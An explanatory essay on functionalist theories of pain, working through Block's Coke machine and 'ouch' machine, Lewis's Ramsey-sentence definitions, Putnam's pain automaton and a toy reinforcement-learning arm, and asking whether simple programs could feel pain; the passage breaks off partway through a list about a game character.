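# Can a simple functional description be enough for pain?

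## What it means to describe pain by its function

According to functionalism, a theory of what mental states are, a state is a pain because of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with other states such as beliefs and desires. What the state consists of does not matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* gives a deliberately simple theory of pain as an example. In it, pain is a state that bodily injury tends to cause, and that tends to produce the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state, anxiety and, unless some stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. On this theory, anything with an inner state that meets these conditions can be in pain, and nothing else can.

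A statement like this is a functional description. It describes how a system's inner states causally relate to its inputs, its outputs and one another, without specifying what those states are made of. The toy theory is also sparse, with few states and few required relations. An engineer could probably build something that fits it, but most people would doubt that the result felt anything. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether a longer description would remove the doubt.

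### Why philosophers turned to function

Functionalists were reacting to two earlier theories, one of which was behaviourism. Behaviourists held that to be in a mental state is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. "Henry has a toothache" would mean roughly that Henry is disposed to moan and rub his jaw. But what people are disposed to do depends on their other mental states. Ned Block gives the example of someone who wants an ice-cream cone. That person will reach for one only if he doesn't mistake it for a tube of axle-grease, and only if he doesn't care more about losing weight. As Block (2007) points out in *What Is Functionalism?*, behaviourists cannot spell out these conditions without mentioning further mental states, which their theory was meant to avoid.

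Hilary Putnam, the philosopher most closely associated with early functionalism, added a more direct counterexample. He imagined a community of people who feel pain but never show it, whom Anderson calls "super-spartans". The opposite case is a community of perfect pretenders, who have every disposition of a person in pain but feel nothing. If both communities are possible, no pattern of behaviour is necessary or sufficient for pain, so pain must depend at least partly on what happens inside the person.

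Brain-state theorists identified pain with a physical-chemical state of the brain. The stock example is the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, which first appeared in 1967, explained that such a theorist has to find one physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share when they are in pain. (Putnam was sure that octopuses feel pain.) It must be a state that no creature incapable of pain could be in, and it must also occur in any extraterrestrial able to suffer.

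Putnam accepted that pain might have the same physical basis in octopuses and mammals, since their eyes evolved separately and arrived at nearly identical structures. But the brain-state theorist wants to identify every psychological state with a physical state of the brain, so the theory would be false if even one state the two animals share, such as hunger, had a different physical basis in each. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is such a state, though he offered this as a judgement of plausibility.

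Philosophers call a functional role multiply realizable when many kinds of thing can fill it. For example, anything that mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine is a carburettor, whatever it is made of. But variety of material doesn't by itself show that a property isn't physical. Block (1978) notes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that wood, metal and glass can all be at the same temperature, and that temperature is still a physical magnitude because the three share an average molecular energy. Functionalists argue that nobody can think of even a remotely plausible physical property that is similarly shared by everything that could fill the role of pain.

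### The Coke machine

If pain is a role, we need an exact way to specify roles. Putnam borrowed one, the machine table, from the theory of computing machines. It lists the output and the next state for each combination of state and input. Block's example in *Troubles with Functionalism* is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten).

| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
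|---|---|---|
| **Nickel goes in** | Give nothing; go to S2 | Give a Coke; go to S1 |
| **Dime goes in** | Give a Coke; stay in S1 | Give a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

Each of the four squares covers one pairing of state and input. Suppose the machine starts in S1 and a customer puts in a nickel, a dime, a dime, a nickel and a nickel. The first nickel yields nothing and moves the machine to S2. The next coin, a dime, yields a Coke and a nickel in change and returns the machine to S1. The second dime yields a Coke, and the machine stays in S1. The next nickel yields nothing and moves the machine to S2, and the last nickel yields a Coke and returns it to S1. The customer has put in thirty-five cents and received three Cokes and a nickel.

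The table specifies only what happens in S2 when a coin arrives and how the machine gets into and out of S2. Reading S2 as "five cents already paid" is our interpretation. S2 could be the position of a lever, a charge in a circuit or even a state of an immaterial soul, provided the soul reliably did what the four squares require. Block suggests that, for a crude picture of functionalism, one might pretend that S1 is a desire for a dime and S2 a desire for a nickel. No functionalist believes this of a Coke machine, but the early functionalists did believe that some far larger table describes a person, and that pain is one of the states in it, defined entirely by its place among the others.

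The example also shows that functionalism adds a requirement on inner states to behaviourism. A dime sometimes produces a Coke and sometimes a Coke with change, so no list of responses to single coins describes the machine. A behaviourist could get every output right by listing responses to whole histories of coins, but such a list places no requirement on what happens inside the machine. Two machines could always give the same outputs for the same sequence of coins while their inner states differed in number and arrangement, and a functionalist could hold that only one of them had the state in question.

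Putnam's tables gave probabilities for the next state and the output, so Block's Coke machine, where both are certain, is a special case. Putnam also required a state to meet further conditions before it counted as pain. A state in a machine table is the condition of the whole system at a moment, so the system can be in only one such state at a time, but a person can be in pain and hungry at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why equating mental states with table states became less popular. Later functionalists mostly start from a psychological theory and replace its mental words with "there are states such that...", which gives a Ramsey sentence. As with the Coke machine, the result describes inputs and outputs in plain words and defines the states between them only by their relations.

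### What it takes to realize a table

A system realizes a functional description when it has states, inputs and outputs that stand in the relations the description requires. Early functionalists sometimes set too weak a standard for this, requiring only that the states in the description could be paired with states the system happened to pass through. Block (1996), in an encyclopedia entry also titled *What is functionalism?*, illustrates the problem with a two-state table for a device that reports whether it has received an odd or an even number of ones. If someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water, waits, and shouts it again, we can call the arrangement of the water at the first shout S1 and the heat it gives off "odd", then call the arrangement at the second shout S2 and the heat "even". If pairing were enough, the bucket would realize the table.

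Pairing is not enough because each square of a table is a conditional that must hold whether or not its input ever arrives. If the input had been a zero, the state we labelled S1 would have had to lead to the output and next state that the table gives for a zero, and nothing about the bucket ensures that. A Coke machine with a jammed dime slot also fails to realize its table. Its behavior matches the table on a day when every customer pays in nickels, but the squares for dimes, which are half the table, are false of it.

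A system that meets all the conditionals realizes the table even if it exists only for an instant and never receives a coin. This matters for the stranger cases in the debate, where a system is supposed to match a human being for an hour or less. The requirement to meet all the conditionals also keeps functionalism from being trivial in the way the bucket suggests, but it does not single out one table per system. Putnam allowed that a system can realize many tables at once, so the functionalist has to claim that creatures in pain realize a particular kind of table.

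### Where the description comes from

Functionalists disagree about where a functional description of pain should come from. Commonsense functionalists (Block writes this view with a capital F) draw it from what everyone knows about the mind. David Lewis, one of the view's main defenders, wanted to use only platitudes, which are things everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows, such as that pain makes people wince and that people try to get away from what hurts them. Psychofunctionalists draw the description from scientific psychology, including processes that no one could discover by reflection, such as the decay of memory traces.

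Commonsense functionalists can count as inputs and outputs only what an ordinary observer could see, such as objects near the body and movements of the limbs. Psychofunctionalists may instead count signals in sensory and motor nerves, so that a paralysed person can still have the outputs that go with pain.

Whether the description comes from common sense or scientific psychology also affects how rich it is. By Block's rough account in *Troubles with Functionalism*, the relations in the commonsense description are a subset of those in the psychofunctional one, so whatever satisfies the psychofunctional description also satisfies the commonsense one, but the reverse can fail. For example, drinkers immediately recognize the taste tannin gives wine, but there are no platitudes about what that taste typically causes. Two sensations with no platitudes to distinguish them would count as the same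 state under a commonsense description. That is a point in favour of psychofunctionalism, but a description of human psychology may fit only humans.

### Letting in too much, or too little

Pain hurts, and the hurting seems to be more than a tendency to wince and worry. Philosophers call such felt qualities qualia: the hurting of pain, the look of red, the taste of tannin. Asked to define them, Block replies, half in jest, with Louis Armstrong's line about jazz, that anyone who has to ask will never know. For this dispute, it is enough to distinguish a state's causal relations from how it feels to be in it. The suspicion that a system could have all the relations without any of the feeling is known as the suspicion of absent qualia.

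Block calls a theory of mind liberal if it ascribes minds to things that have none, and chauvinist if it denies minds to things that have them. Functionalists consider behaviourism liberal because it includes systems that behave the right way but have the wrong internal workings. They consider the brain-state theory chauvinist because it excludes octopuses and anything else that suffers without our kind of brain. Block argues that functionalists avoid neither fault themselves.

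A functional description of pain can be too simple or too closely modeled on humans. If it is too simple, crude devices satisfy it, and they seem to feel nothing. A functionalist who asks for more must explain how much more is enough, and why that amount should produce feeling when slightly less did not. One proposal is to include much of human physiology in the description, which would certainly exclude vending machines. But Block observes that it seems easy to imagine a simple organism that feels pain and shares little of our functional organization, and each requirement copied from humans makes such an organism more likely to be excluded too.

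Philosophers usually call this worry liberalism. In neuroscience it is known as the small network argument, from the title of Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), *Consciousness & the small network argument*. They argue that, for each of several theories of consciousness, a network of a few neurons meets the stated conditions, though hardly anyone would call it conscious. They ask anyone who replies that consciousness takes more complexity to say how much, by what measure, and why. Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, pair this with an "other systems argument", that a theory modelled on the human brain has to determine which other systems are conscious. They suggest that loosely stated theories may be unable to avoid both problems. If the proposed mechanism is a simple computation, a tiny network has it. If it is a complex process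 of the human brain, the theory doesn't determine whether anything else is conscious. This is very close to Block's dilemma, but it starts from laboratory theories. Shevlin (2021), in *Non‐human consciousness and the specificity problem*, describes a related problem, that theories of human consciousness are hard to apply to other creatures because those creatures are unlikely to share the human architecture precisely.

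### Necessary, sufficient, or only a sign

People who argue about these cases often confuse three claims. The first is that a functional description is necessary for pain, so nothing feels pain without satisfying it. The second is that the description is sufficient, so anything that satisfies it feels pain. The third and weakest is that satisfying it is good evidence of pain.

If a crude device fits a functional description but feels nothing, that is evidence only against the description being sufficient. Herzog and his co-authors do not doubt that attention, recurrent connections and complexity matter to consciousness, but think them "often trivially necessary rather than sufficient". Testing whether a functional role is necessary for pain requires a case where someone feels pain without that role. *Troubles with Functionalism* reports that after frontal lobotomy, patients typically say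 that they still have pains but that the pains no longer bother them, and they often have little desire to avoid what causes them. If the patients are right, they still feel pain after it has lost much of its usual role. The case is not decisive. It rests on what the patients say, and they still recognize a pinprick as sharp, so a functionalist can reply that enough of the role remains.

Evidence is a looser relation than either. Fever is good evidence of infection, although some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. Putnam relied on this kind of relation when he remarked that we judge an animal to be in pain or hungry by its behaviour, and that similar behaviour is at least a reason to suspect similar functional organization. A biologist could reasonably conclude from this that an octopus probably feels pain, even if somebody had built a box with the same organization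 and no feeling. But Putnam hoped psychology would one day find the organization that is necessary and sufficient for each mental state, and one such box would be a counterexample to that version of functionalism.

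## A machine that says "ouch"

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block starts from a toy theory in which skin damage causes pain, pain causes worry and makes the sufferer say "ouch", and worry causes brow wrinkling. He turns the theory into a Ramsey sentence, which mentions nothing mental, and points out that a machine simple enough to build would satisfy it.

To follow the rewriting, begin by sorting the theory's vocabulary. "Pain" and "worry" are the mental words that a functionalist wants to define. "Skin damage", "ouch" and "brow wrinkling" name inputs and outputs, which we can understand without knowing anything about minds, so they stay. Next, put a variable in place of each mental word, using the same variable wherever the word recurs. With F1 for "pain" and F2 for "worry", the theory reads: skin damage causes F1, F1 causes F2 and an "ouch", and F2 causes brow wrinkling. This doesn't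 yet assert anything, because F1 and F2 don't name anything. Putting "there are states such that" in front turns it into an assertion, the Ramsey sentence:

> There are states F1 and F2 such that skin damage causes F1, F1 causes both F2 and an "ouch", and F2 causes brow wrinkling.

The sentence says only that such states exist. A definition of pain also has to say who is in which of them. In logical notation, where ∃ means "there is", it is:

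> x is in pain if and only if ∃F1 ∃F2 (skin damage causes F1 & F1 causes "ouch" & F1 causes F2 & F2 causes brow wrinkling & x is in F1)

Changing the last clause to "x is in F2" gives a definition of worry. Neither definition contains a mental word, but they differ because F1 and F2 have different places in the pattern.

### What the rewriting removes

Block's machine has artificial skin, a brow, a tape-recorded "ouch" and two inner states. He doesn't say how it works, but switches would do. Suppose a cut in the skin closes a switch. That switch starts the recording and closes a second switch, which runs a motor that creases the brow. Then F1 is the state of having the first switch closed, and F2 is the state of having the second closed. By the definition, the machine is in pain whenever the first switch is closed, which hardly anyone would believe.

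The theory Block started from is not true of this machine, since cutting its skin doesn't cause pain. The theory is true only of things that feel pain, but Block notes that this is trivial, because the restriction comes entirely from the word "pain". The rewriting removes that word and keeps only the pattern, which two switches can have. So a definition of this sort leaves out anything about pain that the theory never mentioned, and it can also lose part of what the theory said.

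Putting the word back would make the definition circular. A similar problem arises with outputs. David Armstrong, another commonsense functionalist, argued that "behaviour" in such a definition has to mean physical behaviour, because behaviour that implies a mind would presuppose what the definition is supposed to explain. The definition therefore has to treat "ouch" as a sound rather than a complaint, and a tape recorder can make that sound.

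Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, uses a detective story to argue that the rewriting loses nothing. A detective announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, and relates what each of them did. His listeners know nothing about X, Y and Z except what he tells them, so he could have begun "there exist X, Y and Z such that..." and told them practically as much. If it turns out that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, and that no other three people did, the listeners have to conclude that X is Plum. Lewis thought we would some day discover in the same way which neural state pain is. On his view, "pain" means the state that fills a certain causal role, so once physiologists find out which state fills it, the identity follows.

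But "X" was a new name with no meaning outside the story, whereas nobody introduced "pain" as part of a theory. Lewis agreed that the idea of mental words beginning as theoretical terms was a myth. He called it a good myth if the words now mean what they would have meant had it been true, and he adopted this as an untested working hypothesis. His only evidence was that the platitudes of commonsense psychology seem true by definition, which would also explain why so many philosophers have found behaviourism plausible.

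Block thinks that even if the platitudes are true by definition, each mental word might be definable only with the help of other mental words, and none in wholly non-mental terms. If we define pain as the cause of worry, and worry as the effect of pain, we haven't agreed to define pain as the cause of *something*, which would cover nearly everything. Block is right about the logic. This doesn't refute Lewis's hypothesis, but Lewis needs a better argument that a long enough non-mental definition would capture what "pain" means.

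### One more part at a time

Functionalists can easily reply that nobody holds the toy theory. Speaks (2018), in the lecture notes *Liberalism, chauvinism, and the problem of missing qualia*, says the natural reply is that the real role of pain is much more complicated, so the machine doesn't have it. We can test this reply by adding clauses to the toy theory and asking how hard each would be for an engineer to satisfy.

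Pain makes people pull away from whatever is hurting them. A third switch and a set of motorized wheels would give the machine that behaviour. Adding a *desire* to get away to the clause about avoidance would not rule the machine out, because "desire" is a mental word and the rewriting turns it into a variable too. The clause then requires only a third state that F1 causes and that moves the machine away, which the third switch provides.

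Pain is also distracting. A toothache, for example, makes it harder to do arithmetic. The machine has no task to be distracted from, so we would have to give it one, such as sorting screws by size. The first switch could then divert power from the sorter, so that a damaged machine works slowly and makes mistakes. This needs more than one part, but all the parts are ordinary.

Guarding a wound takes a bit more design. An injured dog keeps its weight off the bad leg even after the thing that hurt it is gone. To do the same, the machine would need a separate sensor for each patch of skin, a way of keeping the damaged patch from touching things, and a switch that stays closed until someone repairs the patch. It would then have a version of F1 for each patch instead of a single on-off state. A competent hobbyist could probably still build it.

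None of these clauses alone rules out a machine of this kind, but some collection of clauses might. A man can go bald even though losing one hair never makes him bald. In the same way, a long description might be enough for pain although no single clause makes the difference.

The clauses were also easy to satisfy because they barely mention other mental states. The machine's "desire" is just whatever turns the wheels. When a person wants to be rid of a toothache, the desire competes with other desires and combines with beliefs about dentists and aspirin, and those beliefs respond to evidence. A theory that required all this would have to include much of what we know about belief and desire. So the functionalist is more convincing when demanding a whole psychology, with pain as one state among very many, than when demanding a longer list of things that pain does. Daniel Dennett later tried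 to give a much fuller account of pain.

*Painful Reasons*, a paper about the unpleasantness of pain, raises another objection that more clauses would not answer. It argues that functionalism gets the order of explanation wrong, because pain has its effects because it hurts, and not the other way around. If so, each clause we add describes another effect of hurting but not the hurting itself. Lewis can partly answer this because he identified pain with the state that fills the role, and that state does cause the pulling away. But on his view the state still counts as pain because of its role, which is the order of explanation the paper rejects.

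### Most of the platitudes

Lewis's own description was much richer than the toy theory. He proposed collecting every platitude about how mental states, sensory stimuli and movements cause one another. A typical one is that someone in certain mental states who receives a certain stimulus has some probability of going into certain other states and moving in a certain way. He also included platitudes that classify states, such as that toothache is a kind of pain. The collection defines all the mental words together, so in his phrase they "stand or fall together". If nothing in a creature comes close to filling the roles, the creature has no pains, beliefs or desires.

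This excludes both the machine with two switches and the one with wheels and a screw sorter. Nothing in either machine fills the roles of memory, hope or belief, so nothing in either fills the role of pain.

But Lewis did not require a creature's states to fit every platitude. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37, his story is strictly true of nobody, yet it should still be possible to say who Y is. Lewis therefore asked only that most of the platitudes hold. Formally, he joined every combination of most of them with "or". The toy theory has four clauses:

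- A: skin damage causes F1.
- B: F1 causes an "ouch".
- C: F1 causes F2.
- D: F2 causes brow wrinkling.

If three out of four counts as most, the theory becomes "A, B and C; or A, B and D; or A, C and D; or B, C and D". A machine with a broken tape recorder satisfies the third combination, so it would still be in pain. We want this result for people, since someone who can no longer speak can still be in pain. But the looser version is harder to use to exclude crude devices, because it is satisfied by everything that satisfies the full list and by some things that don't.

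Lewis needs the allowance because platitudes are often wrong, which Block calls the Problem of Truth. They may even contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pain describes two conflicting threads in the commonsense conception, one of which treats a pain as something in a part of the body. If a pain is in your foot, it is hard to see how it can also be an experience, since experiences don't seem to be in feet. A theory that requires only most of the platitudes to be true can accommodate a few falsehoods like this.

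Block's other objection, which he calls the Problem of Differentiation, is the one about the taste of tannin. Commonsense functionalists have to treat two sensations as one if the same platitudes apply to both. Lewis might avoid this by appealing to his rule that a role with two occupants has no proper occupant. But then a word for the role would name nothing, just as "the moon of Mars" names nothing because Mars has two moons. That is hardly better, since people do have these sensations.

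Block adds that Lewis's answer to the first problem may make the second one worse. Suppose common sense associates ten platitudes with each of two sensations, nine of them shared. Any state that fits all ten for one sensation fits nine for the other, so if nine out of ten is enough, the description no longer distinguishes them. Lewis has to loosen the description to tolerate false platitudes, but tighten it to tell similar sensations apart or to exclude machines.

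Block also argues that a mind could lose all its usual connections to behaviour. He imagines a future in which people have their brains taken out for cleaning while a radio link connects brain and body. If an accident destroyed the body during the cleaning, someone could connect the brain to new sense organs but to nothing that moves, and it would plausibly still have nearly all the mental states we have. Sydney Shoemaker, another functionalist, suggested counting the brain's states as mental if they would play the right roles once the brain was back in a normal body. Block found this promising but replied that we can't tell by common sense which brains could go back into a body without a change in their internal structure, so Shoemaker would have to rely on scientific psychology.

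### The madman and the Martian

Lewis took up a similar problem in "Mad Pain and Martian Pain" (1980). He imagined a madman whose pain has the wrong causes and effects. Exercise brings it on, it turns his mind to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no inclination to avoid it. Lewis also imagined a Martian who responds to injury much as we do, but whose pain is the inflation of cavities in his feet. Alward (2004) explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* that functionalism can't accommodate the madman, because his state doesn't fill the pain role, and the identity theory can't accommodate the Martian, because he has no C-fibre activity.

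Lewis's solution was to look at what a state typically does in a population. Pain in humans is the state that fills the pain role in humans, with few exceptions, and pain in Martians is whatever state fills it in Martians. The madman is in pain because he is in the same state as other humans who are in pain, even though it does something odd in him. (The same reasoning would cover the brain without a body.)

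The answer then depends on which population is appropriate. *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (Schwitzgebel, 2011) sets out Lewis's four tests. The population should be us, since pain is our concept. It should include the individual, the individual should preferably not be exceptional in it, and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. Lewis weighed the tests against one another, so a population can fail one and still be appropriate. Now suppose a factory makes ten thousand of Block's machines.

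| Test | Madman, among humans | Martian, among Martians | "Ouch" machine, among its own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The population is us | Yes | No | No |
| It includes the individual | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The individual is typical of it | No | Yes | Yes |
| It is a natural kind | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |

If we keep the toy role, the machines do almost as well as the Martian. Only the last test could separate them, and a functionalist has little reason to give it much weight. Learning that the Martians had also come out of a factory would be a strange reason to decide that they never suffered.

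Defining pain relative to a population can even make more machines count as being in pain. Suppose one of the ten thousand has a wiring fault, so that its first switch closes when the motor gets warm and sets off a whistle instead of the recording. Nothing it does resembles a response to injury, but it is in the state that fills the toy role in its population, so on Lewis's definition it is in pain, just as the madman is. Building only one machine wouldn't avoid the problem either. Lewis (1983) says in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* that it is right to consider a unique being on its own, and a single working machine fills the toy role by itself.

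The appeal to populations has another odd result. If a disaster killed everyone except people wired like the madman, his state would no longer typically fill the pain role in humans. His pain would apparently stop, though nothing in him had changed. This is the "anesthesia by genocide" of Schwitzgebel's title. Lewis could perhaps avoid this result by counting the dead as part of the population. Raven (2012), in *Is Lewis's Mixed Theory Mixed Up?*, concedes that philosophers widely deride the theory, but defends a new version of it, partly because it can explain cases where whether something is in pain seems indeterminate. Someone might put the factory's machines among those cases, since the tests give different results for them, but a pair of switches doesn't seem to be even a borderline case of pain.

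At the end of his 1980 paper, Lewis insists that pain is a feeling, and that being pain and feeling painful are the same thing. So he can't say that the machines have pain in some thin sense that doesn't hurt, and has to use the role to exclude them. Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, mentions two more parts of the role: pain leads one to judge that one is in pain, and it enables one to recognize pain when it comes again.

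Recognition may be easy to build. In the same postscript, Lewis describes a device that makes a template of any pattern it meets and applies the template to later patterns, and he suggests that we might be rather like that. Judgement is harder to build. The machine could have a third switch labelled "I am in pain", but on Lewis's account the switch would be a judgement only if it were connected to other states in most of the ways that judgements are, according to common sense.

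## Putnam's pain automaton and a small learning program

Lewis started from what everyone knows about pain. Five years earlier, Putnam had started instead by asking what kind of organization a creature needs in order to feel pain. He thought pain might turn out to be a functional state of the whole organism, much as temperature turned out to be mean molecular energy. He didn't mean this as an analysis of the word "pain". People can tell that a stove is hot without having heard of molecules, and they could likewise recognize pain without knowing that it is a functional state.

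He modelled organisms as probabilistic automata, which are systems with machine tables of his probabilistic kind, and he used "Description", with a capital D, for any true statement that a system realizes a particular table. His hypothesis has four parts:

1. Every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton.
2. Every organism that can feel pain has at least one Description of a certain kind.
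3. No organism that can feel pain divides into parts that each have a Description of that kind.
4. For every Description of that kind, there is a set of sensory inputs such that an organism with the Description is in pain when, and only when, it receives some input from the set.

Putnam admitted that condition 1 is empty, since everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. He added condition 3 so that a swarm of bees would not count as a single organism that feels pain. The main requirements for pain are therefore conditions 2 and 4.

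Putnam describes pain as the state of receiving sensory inputs that play a certain role in the organism. According to condition 4, pain is not one of the states in the table. A dog that treads on a thorn may be hungry, frightened or half asleep, so it could be in any one of many table states. Whichever state it is in, it is in pain if the signal from its paw belongs to the right set.

Condition 2 requires organization of "a certain kind", and Putnam said a little about what that might be. He thought it must probably include something like a preference function, or at least a ranking that may leave some outcomes uncompared. It must also include something like an inductive logic, meaning that the machine can learn from experience. He thought it natural to require "pain sensors" too, which normally signal damage to the body or dangerous heat and pressure, and he wanted their signals to rank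 very low in the machine's preferences. The machine may still accept these signals to get something it values more.

Putnam said the organization must include these features, but he did not claim that they are enough. He called the hypothesis "admittedly vague" and offered it as a schema for later psychologists to fill in. He thought the difficult step would be finding a standard form for describing the psychology of different organisms, because conditions 2 and 4 are not precise without one. So a device that had all the listed features and felt nothing would not refute him, but it would show how much the phrase "a certain kind" leaves unspecified.

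### A program with 200 squares

It is easy to write a program for such a device. The following one is an invented illustration, and neither it nor its arithmetic comes from Putnam. Suppose a toy arm hangs over a hot plate. Its plastic fingertip contains a sensor that fires when the plastic gets hot enough to melt. The arm can either touch the plate or stay away. For each action the program stores a value, Q, and at each step it performs the action with the higher value, touching the plate if the two are equal. It then sets r to −1 if the sensor fired and to 0 if it didn't, and corrects the value of the action it has just performed:

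> Q ← Q + 0.5(r − Q)

The arrow means that the number calculated on the right replaces the old value. Each correction moves the value halfway towards the latest result, so three burns in a row take the value of touching from 0 to −0.5, then to −0.75, then to −0.875. Suppose the programmer initially biased the arm towards the plate by starting the value of staying away at −0.75.

| Step | Value of touching | Value of staying away | Action | Sensor | Correction |
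|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.75 | Touch | Fires | Touching drops to −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.75 | Touch | Fires | Touching drops to −0.75 |
| 3 | −0.75 | −0.75 | Touch (tie) | Fires | Touching drops to −0.875 |
| 4 | −0.875 | −0.75 | Stay away | Silent | Staying away rises to −0.5 |

After three burns the arm no longer touches the plate. To write out the whole machine table we need a finite list of values, so we use ten levels: 0 and the nine values that nine burns in a row would produce. The program rounds to the nearest level, or up if the value is halfway between two. For the last correction, at step 4, the formula gives −0.375, which the program rounds to −0.5.

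The full table would have 200 squares and fit on a few sheets of paper. Ten levels for each of two actions make 100 states, and each state has a square for each of two sensor readings. One square covers the case where the value of touching is −0.5, the value of staying away is −0.75 and the sensor fires. In that case, both values are now −0.75 and the arm touches the plate again.

The program has a ranking, because its two values order the actions and the arm follows that order. It can't accept damage in exchange for something better, because it has nothing else to gain. A second sensor, for food, would change that. If food counted +2 and the values could go above zero, touching a hot plate with food on it would bring −1 + 2 = +1, and the arm would keep burning itself.

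It also learns a little from experience. Each value is a running average in which the latest result counts for half. The program can't learn that the plate is hot only when a red lamp is on, because it has no input for the lamp. It also would never learn that someone had unplugged the plate, because it never touches the plate again. Programmers usually address the second problem by having a program occasionally choose the lower-valued action at random. With that change, some of the probabilities in the table would lie between 0 and 1, as Putnam's definition allows. The table would also double to 400 squares, since the program would have to store which action it had just performed.

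The fingertip sensor's function is to detect damage, although a builder rather than evolution gave it that function. The program records its signal as −1, the worst result it can record. The arm therefore has everything on Putnam's list, at least in a rudimentary form, but hardly anyone would believe that it suffers.

A defender of Putnam could object to the word "rudimentary". The arm ranks two actions, but an animal can weigh food, warmth, safety and its young against one another, and it can apply what it learns about one thorn bush to others. Perhaps a "preference function" should require abilities this broad. This is a fair reading of Putnam, who offered the features only as a beginning, but it doesn't specify how broad the abilities must be to be enough for pain, or why.

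### Which number would be the pain?

The toy arm is one of the simplest examples of reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which programs adjust their behaviour in response to numerical rewards. In *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, Tomasik (2014) argues that such programs deserve a very small but nonzero amount of moral concern. He reasons that sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many operations relevant to well-being a mind carries out and how complex they are. Learning programs carry out simplified versions of some of these operations, so in his view they have a tiny share of what matters in animals.

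The claim that the programs resemble animals has real evidence behind it. Many learning programs compute a prediction error:

> δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward the program has just received, V(s) is the value it had predicted for its previous situation, V(s′) is the value it predicts for its new one, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts future rewards. The toy arm never moves to a new situation, so its error is r − Q. Neuroscientists have found that short bursts of dopamine in the midbrain behave much like δ. Unlike the Coke machine, then, the arm shares with animals a rule that their brains seem to use for learning.

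But a rule for learning may have little to do with pain. Tomasik suggests that liking corresponds to the reward r, learning to the error δ, and wanting to the stored tendencies to act. One of his reasons is that after training, the dopamine burst comes when a cue signals a reward, while most of the pleasure comes from consuming it.

If the toy arm's pain corresponded to r, the three burns would hurt equally, because r is −1 each time. If it corresponded to the error, each burn would hurt less than the one before, because the errors are −1, −0.5 and −0.25. If it corresponded to the stored value, the arm would be in the most pain after the third burn and would stay that way, although it never touched the plate again. The arm's movements are not evidence for any one of these answers over the others. Condition 4 of Putnam's hypothesis supports r, because it ties pain to the arrival of an input,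 but Putnam was thinking of organisms that we already know can suffer.

The minus sign doesn't help to locate the pain either. Tomasik considers a program that runs for a fixed number of steps, T, and tries to get the largest total reward. If we add the same constant c to every reward, the total becomes

> (r₁ + c) + (r₂ + c) + … + (r_T + c) = Tc + (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T)

Since Tc is the same whatever the program does, the best actions don't change. Suppose we add 10 to each result and to every value level in the toy arm. A burn now gives 9 and staying away gives 10. The value of touching falls from 10 to 9.5, 9.25 and then 9.125, and the arm touches the plate three times and stops, exactly as before. The two arms have the same machine table, because a table identifies states by their relations and not by the numerals in memory. This is true even though a programmer might describe the original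 arm as punished and the new one as rewarded.

A functionalist has to say that either both arms feel pain or neither does. That seems right, since the sign of a stored number is unlikely to make the difference between agony and delight. The number's size is no more likely to do so. *Artificial Suffering and Pascal's Mugging*, a forum post, argues that if larger stored rewards meant more welfare, the most valuable thing an altruist could do would be to buy computing power to hold longer numbers.

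The functionalist still has to explain what makes the damage signal bad for the arm and not merely less good than no signal. Tomasik thinks the most plausible account is that a bad experience is one an agent tries to escape and to have less of in future. But he notes that avoiding one thing is often the same as seeking another. A program that balances a pole could be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one. The toy arm has the same problem because it has only two actions, so turning away from one means turning towards the other.

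Nothing in a very small system distinguishes pain from a lack of pleasure, but in animals the two may differ. Tomasik cites a model in which dopamine drives approach while serotonin is an opposing signal for punishment, and he suggests that pain may also get its character from everything else happening in the brain at the time. This possible difference gives functionalists a better reason to want a richer description than a general preference for complexity.

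Tomasik doesn't set a threshold below which there is no sentience. He thinks a fruit fly might matter thousands of times more than a learning program for each update the program makes, though he admits he made that figure up. He argues that if sentience had appeared suddenly during evolution, two completely unconscious parents would have had a conscious child, even though parents and children differ very little. But a property can develop gradually without everything having at least a little of it, just as people can go bald gradually even though someone with a full head of hair is not slightly bald.

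He also argues that people who think consciousness is all or nothing should give some probability to the idea that a program has experiences that matter. This is easier to accept, but it is a claim about our uncertainty. If the arm certainly felt a millionth of a pain, that would mean its sparse description was enough for pain, but a one-in-a-million chance that it feels pain would not.

### Adding parts to a game character

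Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, gives a different verdict on simple programs, although he is a functionalist and believes the right program would be conscious on any hardware. His first example is a few lines of code that keep adding 1 to a variable called "my_pain" and printing the result as a pain level. He doesn't care about it at all. Renaming the variable "my_pleasure" or "flibbertygibbets" would change the word on the screen and nothing else of interest. The same is true of renaming "damage" and "value" in the toy arm, since those are also our labels.

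He then takes the main character of a puzzle game, *MESH: Hero*, which has to reach an exit while avoiding obstacles and enemies, and imagines giving it more and more abilities:

- It searches for its own route to the exit.
- It detects only what is in its line of sight, so it has to explore and build up a record of the level.
- One in every hundred pixels of its skin becomes a damage sensor, and a contact there makes it move away.
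- It gets a health score of 1,000, which drops by 1 for a contact on the skin and by 5 for one deeper inside.
- Its sensors send signals that travel to a "brain" in its head, and the brain triggers the withdrawal.

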